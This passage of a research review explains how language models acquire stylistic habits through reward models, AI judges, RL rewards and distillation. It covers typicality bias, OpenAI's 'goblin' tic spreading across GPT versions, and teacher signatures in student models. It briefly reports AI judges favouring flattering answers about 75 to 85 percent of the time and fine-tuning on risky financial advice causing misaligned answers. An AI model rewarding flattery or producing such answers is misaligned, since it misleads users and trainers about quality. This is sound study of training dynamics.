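Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The reward models had not chosen structured or sycophantic answers more often than people did, so training them to mark those features down made them choose such answers less often than people did. The vagueness result calls for some caution because three of the authors judged those pairs, which required expert knowledge, and they knew what they were testing for. The researchers did not use the repaired reward models to train a language model, so it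 is unknown how much its prose would change.

### A preference for familiar text

Counterfactual pairs can only test features that someone has thought of. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general bias, which it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. If raters do the same, they will favor conventional wording even when it makes the answer no better.

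The researchers measured how conventional a text is by the probability that a base model gives it. They took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness, and kept only pairs with equal correctness ratings. The answer that the base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater, depending on the base model, when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

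However, the clearer or better organized of two equally correct answers may also be easier to predict, and raters would be right to prefer it. In four more datasets, the researchers found that the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 points more often than chance. These datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the researchers couldn't match answers for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of them. The paper lists the ratings in another, Skywork, as "hybrid", which casts some doubt on Bharadwaj and colleagues' description of the Skywork choices as human.

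The argument that this bias narrows a model's output takes two steps. Suppose that the reward consists of an answer's true value plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(answer) = r_true(answer) + α × log p_ref(answer)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the ideal result of preference training gives

p(answer) ∝ p_ref(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(answer) / β)

When answers have equal true value, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Any α above zero makes the exponent larger than 1, which moves probability toward the answers that were already most likely. If a model opens a story in one of three equally good ways, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, an exponent of 2 changes them to about 66, 24 and 11 percent. An exponent of 5 raises the most common opening to 92 percent.

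The direction of the effect follows from the assumptions, but its size is harder to determine. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 obtained by putting 0.57 straight into the formula. The derivation also assumes that the model used to measure familiarity is the same as the reference model, but the reference model has usually been through SFT, unlike the base models used for the estimates.

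More ratings would not remove the bias. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that even a perfect reward model would reproduce it, because the raters have it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that such effects persist as preference data grow.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured the variety of poems written by Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, after each training step. Diversity, scored by how much the poems differ in meaning, was 45.4 percent in the base model, 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. The halving under DPO fits their theory, but the larger fall in percentage points came during SFT, which uses no preference ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that SFT can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, so typicality bias can hardly be the only cause. Tülu 3 could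 still write varied poems, since diversity stayed at around 30 percent when the researchers asked for several poems along with their probabilities instead of one poem at a time.

Typicality bias explains sameness better than it explains particular idioms. The Llama base model in Juzek and Ward's study hardly ever used "nuanced", so a preference for text that a base model rates as probable is unlikely to explain why the word became common. Some repeated story elements have a more direct source. *Verbalized Sampling* prints three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye," and in all three a woman named Elara has vanished. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with the name Elias and a lighthouse, and cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced it to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Typicality bias could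 strengthen a pattern like that once SFT has made it probable in the model's output.

### When two models write the pairs

The rater's taste matters less if the two answers in a pair always come from the same two models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes making preference pairs without a rater, by always treating a larger model's answer as better than one from a smaller model in the same family. This saves the roughly $10,000 it would cost to have GPT-4o rate the Tülu 3 data. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when it could already write something better than either.

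Their simplest test used bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 of them per answer on average. The researchers trained copies of it on answers with two or three headings, which is fewer than it already used:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
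| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT, which imitates examples, moved the model toward the number of headings in them. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and far past both, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. The DPO formula rewards widening the gap in probability between the two answers and sets no target for the number of headings. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the increase.

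The last row of the table matters most for inherited habits. When both answers in every pair had three headings, the model's habit of writing twice as many barely changed. An idiom that two older models use equally often would probably survive such training too. If the preferred model used it slightly more often, the trained model could end up using it far more than either of them.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much such a difference reveals. Suppose that the preferred model uses some feature in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share p_r. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when it doesn't help, can pick out the preferred answer with an accuracy of

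1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

Suppose every preference pair marks a larger model's answer as better than a smaller model's. If the larger model uses bold type in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, a reward model that picks the answer with bold type, and guesses when both or neither have it, is 75 percent accurate without using any information about which answer is correct. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs repeat the difference. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in mathematics and fewer in programming, the two may look alike on average, but a reward model can still use headings to predict the preferred answer within each subject.

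In real pairs, length alone was often enough to tell the two models' answers apart. Gemma 2 27B wrote the longer answer 87 percent of the time when paired with its 9B version, and Qwen3 4B did so 82 percent of the time against Qwen3 0.6B. In a comparison dataset, where many models wrote the answers and an AI judge ranked them, the preferred answer was longer in 55 percent of pairs. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, so the researchers tested formatting in one of those pairs. They gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, from answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83 percent at separating the two models' answers, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For another pair, which they picked as an extreme case, the score was 100 percent.

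Models trained on such pairs became very good at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but their benchmark results hardly improved. A small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the comparison dataset and lost 0.1 when trained on pairs written by two models. Geng and colleagues had found that their recipe matched Tülu 3's results, so the benefit seems to depend on which models write the answers and which model learns from them.

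Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to remove the stylistic differences one by one, so they tested their explanation indirectly. They had nine models write the answers, still without a judge, so that no single model's style would distinguish the preferred answers. Average results improved for three of the four models they trained. This fits their explanation, but answers from nine models also differ in content, which could also account for the improvement. The researchers measured benchmark scores rather than the trained models' prose, so the bold-heading experiment is more direct evidence that a model learns the style difference itself.

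### When an AI judge does the rating

When many models write the answers, developers can no longer use model size to tell which answer is better, so they usually turn to an AI judge. These judges often favor style more strongly than people do. In *From Lists to Emojis*, GPT-4 typically favored length, bold type, lists and exclamation marks more strongly than human raters did, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their rewritten pairs, the models chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

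*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five AI judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 points more often than people did, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. But the human rate came from only two people and 30 pairs, and one person's choices could not be distinguished from random clicking. Excluding that person would raise the human rate from about 57 to 67 percent and shrink each gap by about 10 points.

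A larger dataset suggests that model judges share a general taste for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. For products, the models chose the model-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. They chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time.

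Żatuchin asked whether each model favored its own writing beyond this. Across all three kinds of text, the extra preference was 1.9 points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it was small or absent. The five models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old, and choosing a product is a different task from rating an answer. But if newer judges behave similarly, a developer can't avoid the problem by using another company's model as the judge, because a judge from any of these families would tend to reward the features that models, including older ones, have in common.

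Typicality bias, a preference for predictable text, may be part of the reason reward models and preference pairs exaggerate a liking for style. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which language models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever had written it. Żatuchin also cites work in which rewriting both of the answers being compared in the same style reduced judges' preference for their own output by a third to a half.

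In fiction, an AI judge may hardly distinguish one model's story from another's. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, and hid the source from the raters. People rated the two groups about equally on most of 11 qualities. For novelty, they gave the human stories an average of 3.03 out of 5 and the models' stories 3.18, while an AI judge gave 4.20 and 4.90. For overall creativity, the AI judge gave every model-written story a perfect 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90, a gap no wider than the one in people's ratings. If every story gets a 5, training on that score gives a model no reason to drop a stock name or phrase.

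### Whose taste is the right one?

Raters may like these features, in which case a reward model should favor them. This seems to be true of lists. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and training the models to score lists lower made them agree with people slightly less. *Judging the Judges* likewise allows that GPT-4o may favor markdown because it makes answers easier to read.

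Whether a preference counts as a bias also depends on who is asked. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited most of their judges online in the United States and Britain, and other readers might have liked the jargon. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare passages by expert writers and by AI. When the models were prompted without extra training, the odds that a trained reader would choose a passage for its quality were nearly eight times as high for human passages as for AI ones. The general readers favored the AI passages, with odds of 1.8 to 1, but they barely agreed with one another, so this result is an average over people with different tastes.

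*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses differences in readers' tastes to explain why studies of AI fiction reach opposite conclusions. It treats each reader's judgment as a sum of the text's features, weighted by that reader's taste. A standard reward model uses the same weights for everyone. If most of the raters like a feature, the language model trained with that reward model will use it even for readers who dislike it.

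Developers can try to steer raters away from style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset whose raters were told to focus on substance, and only 5.9 percent of their written reasons mentioned stylistic factors such as friendliness. But raters may not know what influences them, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found the preference for more probable text in HelpSteer2's ratings.

The reply also works better for a single answer than for a model's whole output. Preferring three headings to two doesn't mean wanting 81, and a rater who sees one answer at a time can't object that a phrase also appears in a thousand others. This applies even when a developer rewards a style on purpose, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality.

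## OpenAI's goblins: a rewarded habit that spread across model versions

One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to be enthusiastic about knowledge and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also rewarded this style during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) reports that, as an unexpected result, the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, even in conversations where the user had not chosen Nerdy.

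Outside researchers can only guess which rewards shaped a commercial model, but OpenAI could check its own rewards. OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings went into the Nerdy reward, so the case is more about rewards in general than about raters' taste.

### How OpenAI traced the word

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. A very rare word can still be rare after a large percentage increase. The company also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

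With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the increase was bigger. Some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI investigated again and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without the personality:

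(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit didn't come from a broad internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. The argument is weak on its own, because a prompt that asks for playful language would bring out any playful habit the model had, wherever it came from. Goblins would probably have been somewhat concentrated in Nerdy even if no reward had favored them.

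The rewards provide stronger evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the rollouts with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both prompt more goblins and earn higher scores. It doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. But if goblins tend to appear in playful answers, and playfulness raises the score, training will make goblins more common even if the word itself has no effect on the score.

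### The same rise without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. This explains why Nerdy responses mentioned goblins more often, but not why a third of the mentions came from responses without the personality. To find out whether the habit was transferring, the company tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

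The same relative rise can look very different in absolute terms. Suppose a model mentions goblins 78 times per 10,000 responses with the prompt and once per 10,000 without it. If training triples both rates, they become 234 and 3. Someone testing the default personality could easily miss the rise from 1 to 3, but it would add 20,000 mentions for every 100 million responses.

The equal proportions suggest that training made goblins more likely in every context. If training added the same amount to a rare word's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) in every context, the word's frequency would grow by about the same factor everywhere. OpenAI's result looks much more like this than like a habit learned only for the Nerdy prompt's request for playfulness, which would have left mentions without the prompt flat. The same internal numbers produce the model's answers with and without the prompt,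 and the reward did not penalize goblins when the prompt was absent.

However, any other training change that favored lively writing in general would have produced the same pattern. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case in Beam, an open model from the American company Reflection. Reflection trained Beam partly on tasks in which it had to get missing information from a simulated user. Afterwards, Beam also asked unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. The engineers added two graders to the reward for those conversations. One penalized unnecessary content, such as needless follow-ups, and the other penalized answers that held something back, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. Follow-up questions then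 became less common. This case is also observational, but it makes it more plausible that a habit useful in one kind of task can spread to others. Reflection's remedy was to penalize the habit where it wasn't wanted, which OpenAI doesn't mention doing with goblins.

### From rollouts to training data

OpenAI proposes a loop to explain how a habit passes to the next model, since transfer within one training run can't explain this. In this loop, the reward favors a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts as SFT examples, and the model trained on them produces the word more readily. Rollouts that end up in preference data could have a similar effect.

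OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other overused creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings support the claim that the habit had entered the training examples. OpenAI doesn't state what share of the examples contained the words or which model wrote them, so it's hard to judge how much those examples contributed to the habit.

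Developers commonly reuse rollouts as training examples. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as a series of rounds, each with new answers written by models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on selected rollouts, and then ran reinforcement learning again. Reflection generated some of Beam's SFT examples from its own reinforcement learning tasks. For tasks involving tools, it kept only rollouts that earned full reward and passed further checks, with at most three per task. This kind of selection gives a rewarded idiom an extra advantage. If 60 percent of answers with the idiom pass, compared with 50 percent of those without it, selection alone multiplies the odds of the idiom appearing in a new example by 1.2.

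Reflection used the same loop on purpose. It wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer, but the model rarely did so at first, and reinforcement learning can only reward behavior that appears in some rollouts. The engineers therefore sampled an earlier version of Beam, which had already gone through reinforcement learning on such questions, 16 times per question. They built SFT examples from the results, about two-thirds of them admissions of not knowing, and then rewarded the behavior again. Confident errors fell on held-out questions. The goblin habit spread in much the same way, though nobody planned it, because an earlier model's reward shaped the examples that a later model learned from.

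### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Slashdot, a technology news site, noted that people had complained on social media about goblins appearing in unrelated conversations. When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees noticed the habit immediately.

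OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so fixing the problem in ChatGPT came too late for the new model.

This weakens GPT-5.5 as evidence for inheritance through data. OpenAI writes that the model never launched with Nerdy, but the Nerdy reward may still have been active during its training. If it was, GPT-5.5 could have learned to mention goblins from the reward, from earlier models' answers in the SFT data, or from both. The case does show that removing a personality from the product doesn't remove its effects from models already in training.

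### How a small advantage compounds

The loop can turn a modest advantage into a large one because each generation starts from the last one's result. Suppose that the odds of a goblin in an answer are 1 to 100 and that a round of training multiplies them by 2.6, the factor worked out earlier for a 52.4 percent preference with β at 0.1. If every generation starts as an exact copy of the previous one and meets the same reward, the odds to 100 develop like this:

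1 → 2.6 → 6.8 → 17.6

After three rounds, about 15 percent of answers contain a goblin, up from about 1 percent. The penalty term doesn't prevent this, because each generation's reference model already has the previous generation's habit of mentioning goblins.

Now suppose that the developer notices the habit after the second round, when the odds are 6.8 to 100:

| What the developer does | Odds to 100 after round 3 | After round 4 |
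|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6 | 45.7 |
| Removes the reward only | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Filters the data only | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Does both | 1 | 1 |

Removing the reward stops the habit from growing but keeps it at the same level, because the new model still copies the old one's answers. For filtering, this example assumes that each new generation returns to the original odds of 1 to 100 before reinforcement learning begins. The reward then raises the odds to 2.6 to 100 again.

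A real filter will miss some examples. If it only halves the odds of the habit in each generation, the reward outweighs the filtering, and the odds still grow by a factor of 1.3 per generation. To shrink the habit while the reward is active, filtering has to cut the odds by more than about 62 percent per generation.

The assumption that each model exactly copies its predecessor is also too strong, because developers draw on other sources and often start from a new base model. If half of the examples came from the predecessor and the other half mentioned goblins at the original rate, three rounds would lead to a ratio of about 7 to 100 instead of 18 to 100. As long as the word is rare, the habit levels off if the predecessor supplies less than about 38 percent of the examples.

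The fixed factor of 2.6 describes only the ideal end point of a round of training. Reflection's engineers use an equation for the speed of change instead. They borrowed it from population genetics, where similar equations describe how a gene variant spreads:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π × (1 − π)

π is the share of rollouts that show some behavior, and L is the behavior's log-odds. The selective advantage, g, is how much better the behavior scores than the alternatives, in standard deviations of the rewards among rollouts for the same request. The factor κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behavior becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. If g is close to zero, the behavior stays at the level SFT gave it, as in the table row where the developer removes only the reward.

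This equation implies that a rare behavior becomes more common slowly at first. When it appears in 1 percent of rollouts, π × (1 − π) is about 0.01. At 10 percent it is 0.09, so the log-odds rise about nine times as fast for the same advantage. A habit could therefore look harmless in one model and become a problem in the next, even if the reward stays the same. The goblins' history from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 would fit this pattern, but the public figures are too sparse to test it.

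Reflection fitted the constant on one training run. A companion equation for the reward then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual increases, compared with 0.46 for a simpler estimate. The engineers also report that the equation for behaviors correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards. They used such predictions to design filters and reward changes aimed at the habits of leaning on templates and adding unnecessary markdown formatting. Because the 318 runs tested predictions of reward, they support the general approach more than they support a forecast for any single word.

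Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The paper focuses on misaligned traits, but a verbal tic that a reward happens to favor is the same kind of problem. With the scores and mention rates from OpenAI's runs, the framework could help explain how goblin mentions spread within a training run. It would not explain how they passed from one generation's rollouts to the next one's SFT data, because that step happens outside reinforcement learning.

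### What each remedy could reach

Retiring the Nerdy personality did not require retraining GPT-5.4. Based on OpenAI's figures, the model's mentions of "goblin" should have fallen by about two-thirds if the users who had chosen Nerdy got default responses instead. The remaining third came from responses generated without the Nerdy prompt, which the retirement did not affect.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt not to talk about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also forbids mentioning gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Such an instruction takes effect immediately, but it leaves the model itself unchanged and applies only to the product whose prompt contains it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free".

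OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words, and both changes affect future models. A word filter is easy to apply to goblins, which seldom come up in ordinary answers. It's less suitable for pigeons, which people do ask about, and it misses any creature not on its list, so an answer about a badger in the same whimsical style would pass.

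Deleting examples may not remove a habit. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples. They then ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a given habit, deleted the top 10 percent and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording that told users their feelings are valid, for instance, but deleting 10 percent of the data didn't make the model say this any less. The researchers also removed the markers for bold type from every training example, but the model still used bold in as many of its answers as before.

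Their best guess is that the model had already learned these habits before SFT, as part of a general idea of how an AI assistant talks. Earlier training had included assistant-style text, and fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out many of the same habits. Filtering did work in a test where the researchers knew the source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more broadly, with 6,000 harmless ones. An AI judge flagged 97 percent of the risky examples, and deleting everything it flagged reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 19 percent to zero.

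The goblin habit may be more like the financial advice than bold type, because it has a recent and fairly specific source and people hardly expect an assistant to talk about goblins. But Rosser and Lee used a small model and a shortened form of fine-tuning, so their results don't establish what would happen at OpenAI's scale.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* suggests that replacing the affected answers can work better than deleting them. The researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from OLMo's training data. When a newer Gemini model had written the answers, the fine-tuned model often produced text doubting that the year was really 2026, as Gemini models tend to do, but it didn't when the researchers used OLMo's original answers.

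They then focused on the 734 requests where one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for those requests and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubts. Deleting the 734 requests and keeping Gemini's other answers had almost no effect. The researchers describe this as neighboring behavior leaking in to fill the gap. OLMo's answers showed the model a different way to handle dates, while deletion left it to generalize from Gemini's other answers.

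The result may not apply to goblins, because doubting the date is not a habit of wording. If it does apply, OpenAI would have done better to rewrite the affected answers in a plainer style, without the creatures, than to delete them. In that case, deletion would also lower the odds in the compounding example by less than the table assumes.

### A missing training run

Evidence from outside OpenAI confirms parts of the story. Users noticed the goblins, and anyone could read the instruction in Codex's published prompt. The evidence for the cause comes only from OpenAI, which chose the comparisons and reported them in a short blog post. Its findings fit together well: the word was concentrated where the reward applied, the reward favored it, mentions also rose outside that setting, and the word appeared in the next model's training data. However, all of these findings are observations of training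 that had already happened.

A direct test would repeat part of the training with the Nerdy reward switched off and everything else unchanged. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the inherited data, OpenAI would need to train four versions, one for each combination of reward on or off and goblin examples included or removed. If the version with neither still developed the habit, the company's explanation would be incomplete. Smaller models would take less compute to train, but they might not pick up the habit in the same way.

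Later GPT models offer a rougher check, since OpenAI could train them from the start without the reward and on filtered data. However, OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, and there seems to be no public count of creature words in later models, so it is unclear whether the habit is gone. Even if it is, there would be no way to tell from these models which remedy worked, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together.

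## What a student model takes from its teacher's style

OpenAI searched its own training examples for goblins, but it did not publish a comparison with a model trained without them. Researchers elsewhere can run that kind of comparison on a small scale by choosing a teacher, training a student on its answers, and checking which of the teacher's habits appear in the student's writing. The student picks up the teacher's favorite words and also the order in which it arranges nouns, verbs and adjectives. These word-order patterns are much harder to filter out than individual words.

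### Recognizing a teacher by its grammar

If a student copies its teacher's style, someone who sees only the student's text should be able to name the teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught You That?* with five candidate teachers: Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Each teacher summarized news articles, film reviews and biomedical papers, answered quiz questions with its reasoning written out, and responded to 10,000 general instructions. Random guessing would pick the right teacher 20 percent of the time.

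Comparing the wording directly did not reliably identify the teacher. On one set of science questions, a student of the smaller Llama shared slightly more vocabulary with the larger Llama (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with its real teacher (0.54). A classifier that saw only such similarity scores did about as well as chance. Word overlap probably failed because all summaries of one article share its names and facts, which outweigh the small differences in phrasing. Measuring the probability each candidate teacher assigned to the student's text also failed. Gemma, for instance, gave low probabilities to summaries by its own student.

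A part-of-speech template is the sequence of parts of speech in a phrase, without the words themselves. In the sentence "The film is a moving portrait of grief," the words "a moving portrait of" form the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. "The book is a careful history of salt" contains the same template, although the two sentences share no nouns or adjectives. A model that often sums up its subject this way will do so whether it is writing about films or salt, so the template depends less on the topic than the words do.

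Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common four-word templates in the teachers' text and trained a simple classifier to recognize each teacher from them. They then ran it on the students' text, and did the same with a classifier that used sequences of one to four actual words:

| Task | Correct with templates (percent) | Correct with word sequences (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 60 | 58 |
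| Biomedical summaries | 71 | 68 |
| Film review summaries | 54 | 44 |
| Common-sense questions | 69 | 56 |
| Science questions | 51 | 48 |
| Questions about relationships between quantities | 59 | 50 |
| General instructions | 55 | 56 |

The paper's text gives different figures for some of these tasks, but templates still do better on the same ones. Word sequences worked fairly well here, though they had failed badly as a measure of overlap. A trained classifier can learn which few sequences are typical of a teacher, while an overlap score counts every word. So the students seem to have picked up phrases as well as grammar, and the grammar was usually somewhat easier to recognize.

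### Measuring how much of a signature passes on

Developers today distill into much stronger models than GPT-2. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The teachers were GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. Each student trained on roughly 1,000 of one teacher's answers to either mathematics problems or conversational requests. The researchers kept the students that had improved at their task, 19 of 24 in each group.

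To describe a teacher's signature, a program labels the parts of speech in the first 2,000 characters of 200 answers and counts every run of three to five labels. Punctuation and symbols count as labels too. It then scores each run by

score = ln( (p + 0.00001) / (p_others + 0.00001) )

where p is the run's share of all runs in the teacher's text and p_others is its average share in the other models' text. The small constant avoids division by zero. A run that makes up 0.4 percent of one model's text and 0.1 percent of the others' scores about 1.4. The signature consists of the ten highest-scoring runs that appear in at least 20 of the answers.

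These signatures correspond to habits a reader can recognize. Qwen3 8B repeatedly writes "let me" plus a verb, as in "let me try". Llama 3.3 divides its answers with headings such as "Step 1". GPT-OSS drops subjects and articles when it reasons ("Need third", "Thus answer").

Because some of this is formatting, Jang and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing markdown and mathematical notation. Nine of Qwen's ten patterns stayed the same, as did five or six of GPT-OSS's. None of Llama's ten remained, but only because they had included the hash marks that produce headings. The words "Step 1: Define" were still there, but with a different sequence of labels.

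The students also still resembled their teachers after the researchers removed the formatting. They measured the distance between two models' patterns on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (nothing in common). They then calculated how much closer each student was to its teacher than to the other candidates, and how much this difference grew during training. On average, it grew by 0.340 with the formatting and by 0.338 without it. It grew for all 19 students, whichever part of the answer the researchers looked at.

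In a further test that kept formatting and used the same sampling settings for every teacher, each student moved closer to its own teacher than to any other candidate. The extra movement ranged from 0.081 to 0.234 across students, with the highest average among Llama's students (0.184) and the lowest among GPT-OSS's (0.132).

Most of these figures come from mathematics, where stock phrases are common. In conversation, the full attribution method still identified the teacher for 15 of 19 students, compared with 18 of 19 in mathematics. When the researchers took the real teacher off the list, the method never wrongly identified another model as the teacher in either subject.

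### Later training keeps the signature until a new teacher arrives

Jang and colleagues also looked at twelve public models that other groups had built from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, even though ten had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new text by R1. In 13 public training histories, including those of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the teacher's signature appeared at supervised fine-tuning and remained through every later step.

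This fits the penalty in preference training, which does not discourage a model from keeping the habits it already has. However, the signature did not generally get stronger. On one set of questions, seven of the twelve models showed it more clearly than the distilled model they came from, but on another set only three did.

A student quickly takes on the style of a new teacher. The researchers gave students a second round of SFT on 800 answers by a different model. After the first 200 answers, the method identified the new teacher in all 36 cases. In a separate run with 1,000 answers, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates to test whether the first was still detectable. By the end of that run, the method identified the first teacher in 6 of 18 cases, the rate expected from guessing. The first teacher may have left traces that this method can't detect, but the student's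 dominant writing habits are now the new teacher's.

### What a list of banned words leaves in place

If a developer replaced every "intricate" in a teacher's answers before training a student on them, "an intricate portrait of grief" might become "a detailed portrait of grief", but the student would still learn the same sequence of determiner, adjective, noun and preposition. This is an inference, because neither attribution study tested a word filter. However, the students' resemblance to their teachers hardly changed when Jang and colleagues removed formatting, a much more visible feature than any single word.

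A longer list of suspicious words wouldn't remove a grammatical habit. "Let me check" contains no such word, and deleting the phrase everywhere would damage sentences that need it. A developer has to rewrite the affected sentences or train the model to write differently.

Individual words do pass from teacher to student, even when nobody has any reason to prefer them. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, planted such a preference on purpose so that the owner of a model could recognize its students. At each position in the text, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary, and the teacher slightly favors the selected tokens. A student trained on this text comes to favor them too. The owner then calculates the average probability, g, that the student picks a selected token in n test passages. If the student had nothing to do with the key, the chance of a value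 as high as g would be at most

exp(−2n × (g − γ)²)

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key selects. With half the vocabulary selected, 1,000 passages and g at 55 percent, the chance is below 0.7 percent.

The key is random, so the student's preference must come from the teacher's text rather than from raters' taste or ordinary English usage. This is cleaner evidence of inheritance than most observations of "delve" or em dashes, which two models could have picked up from a common source.

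### Style and ability

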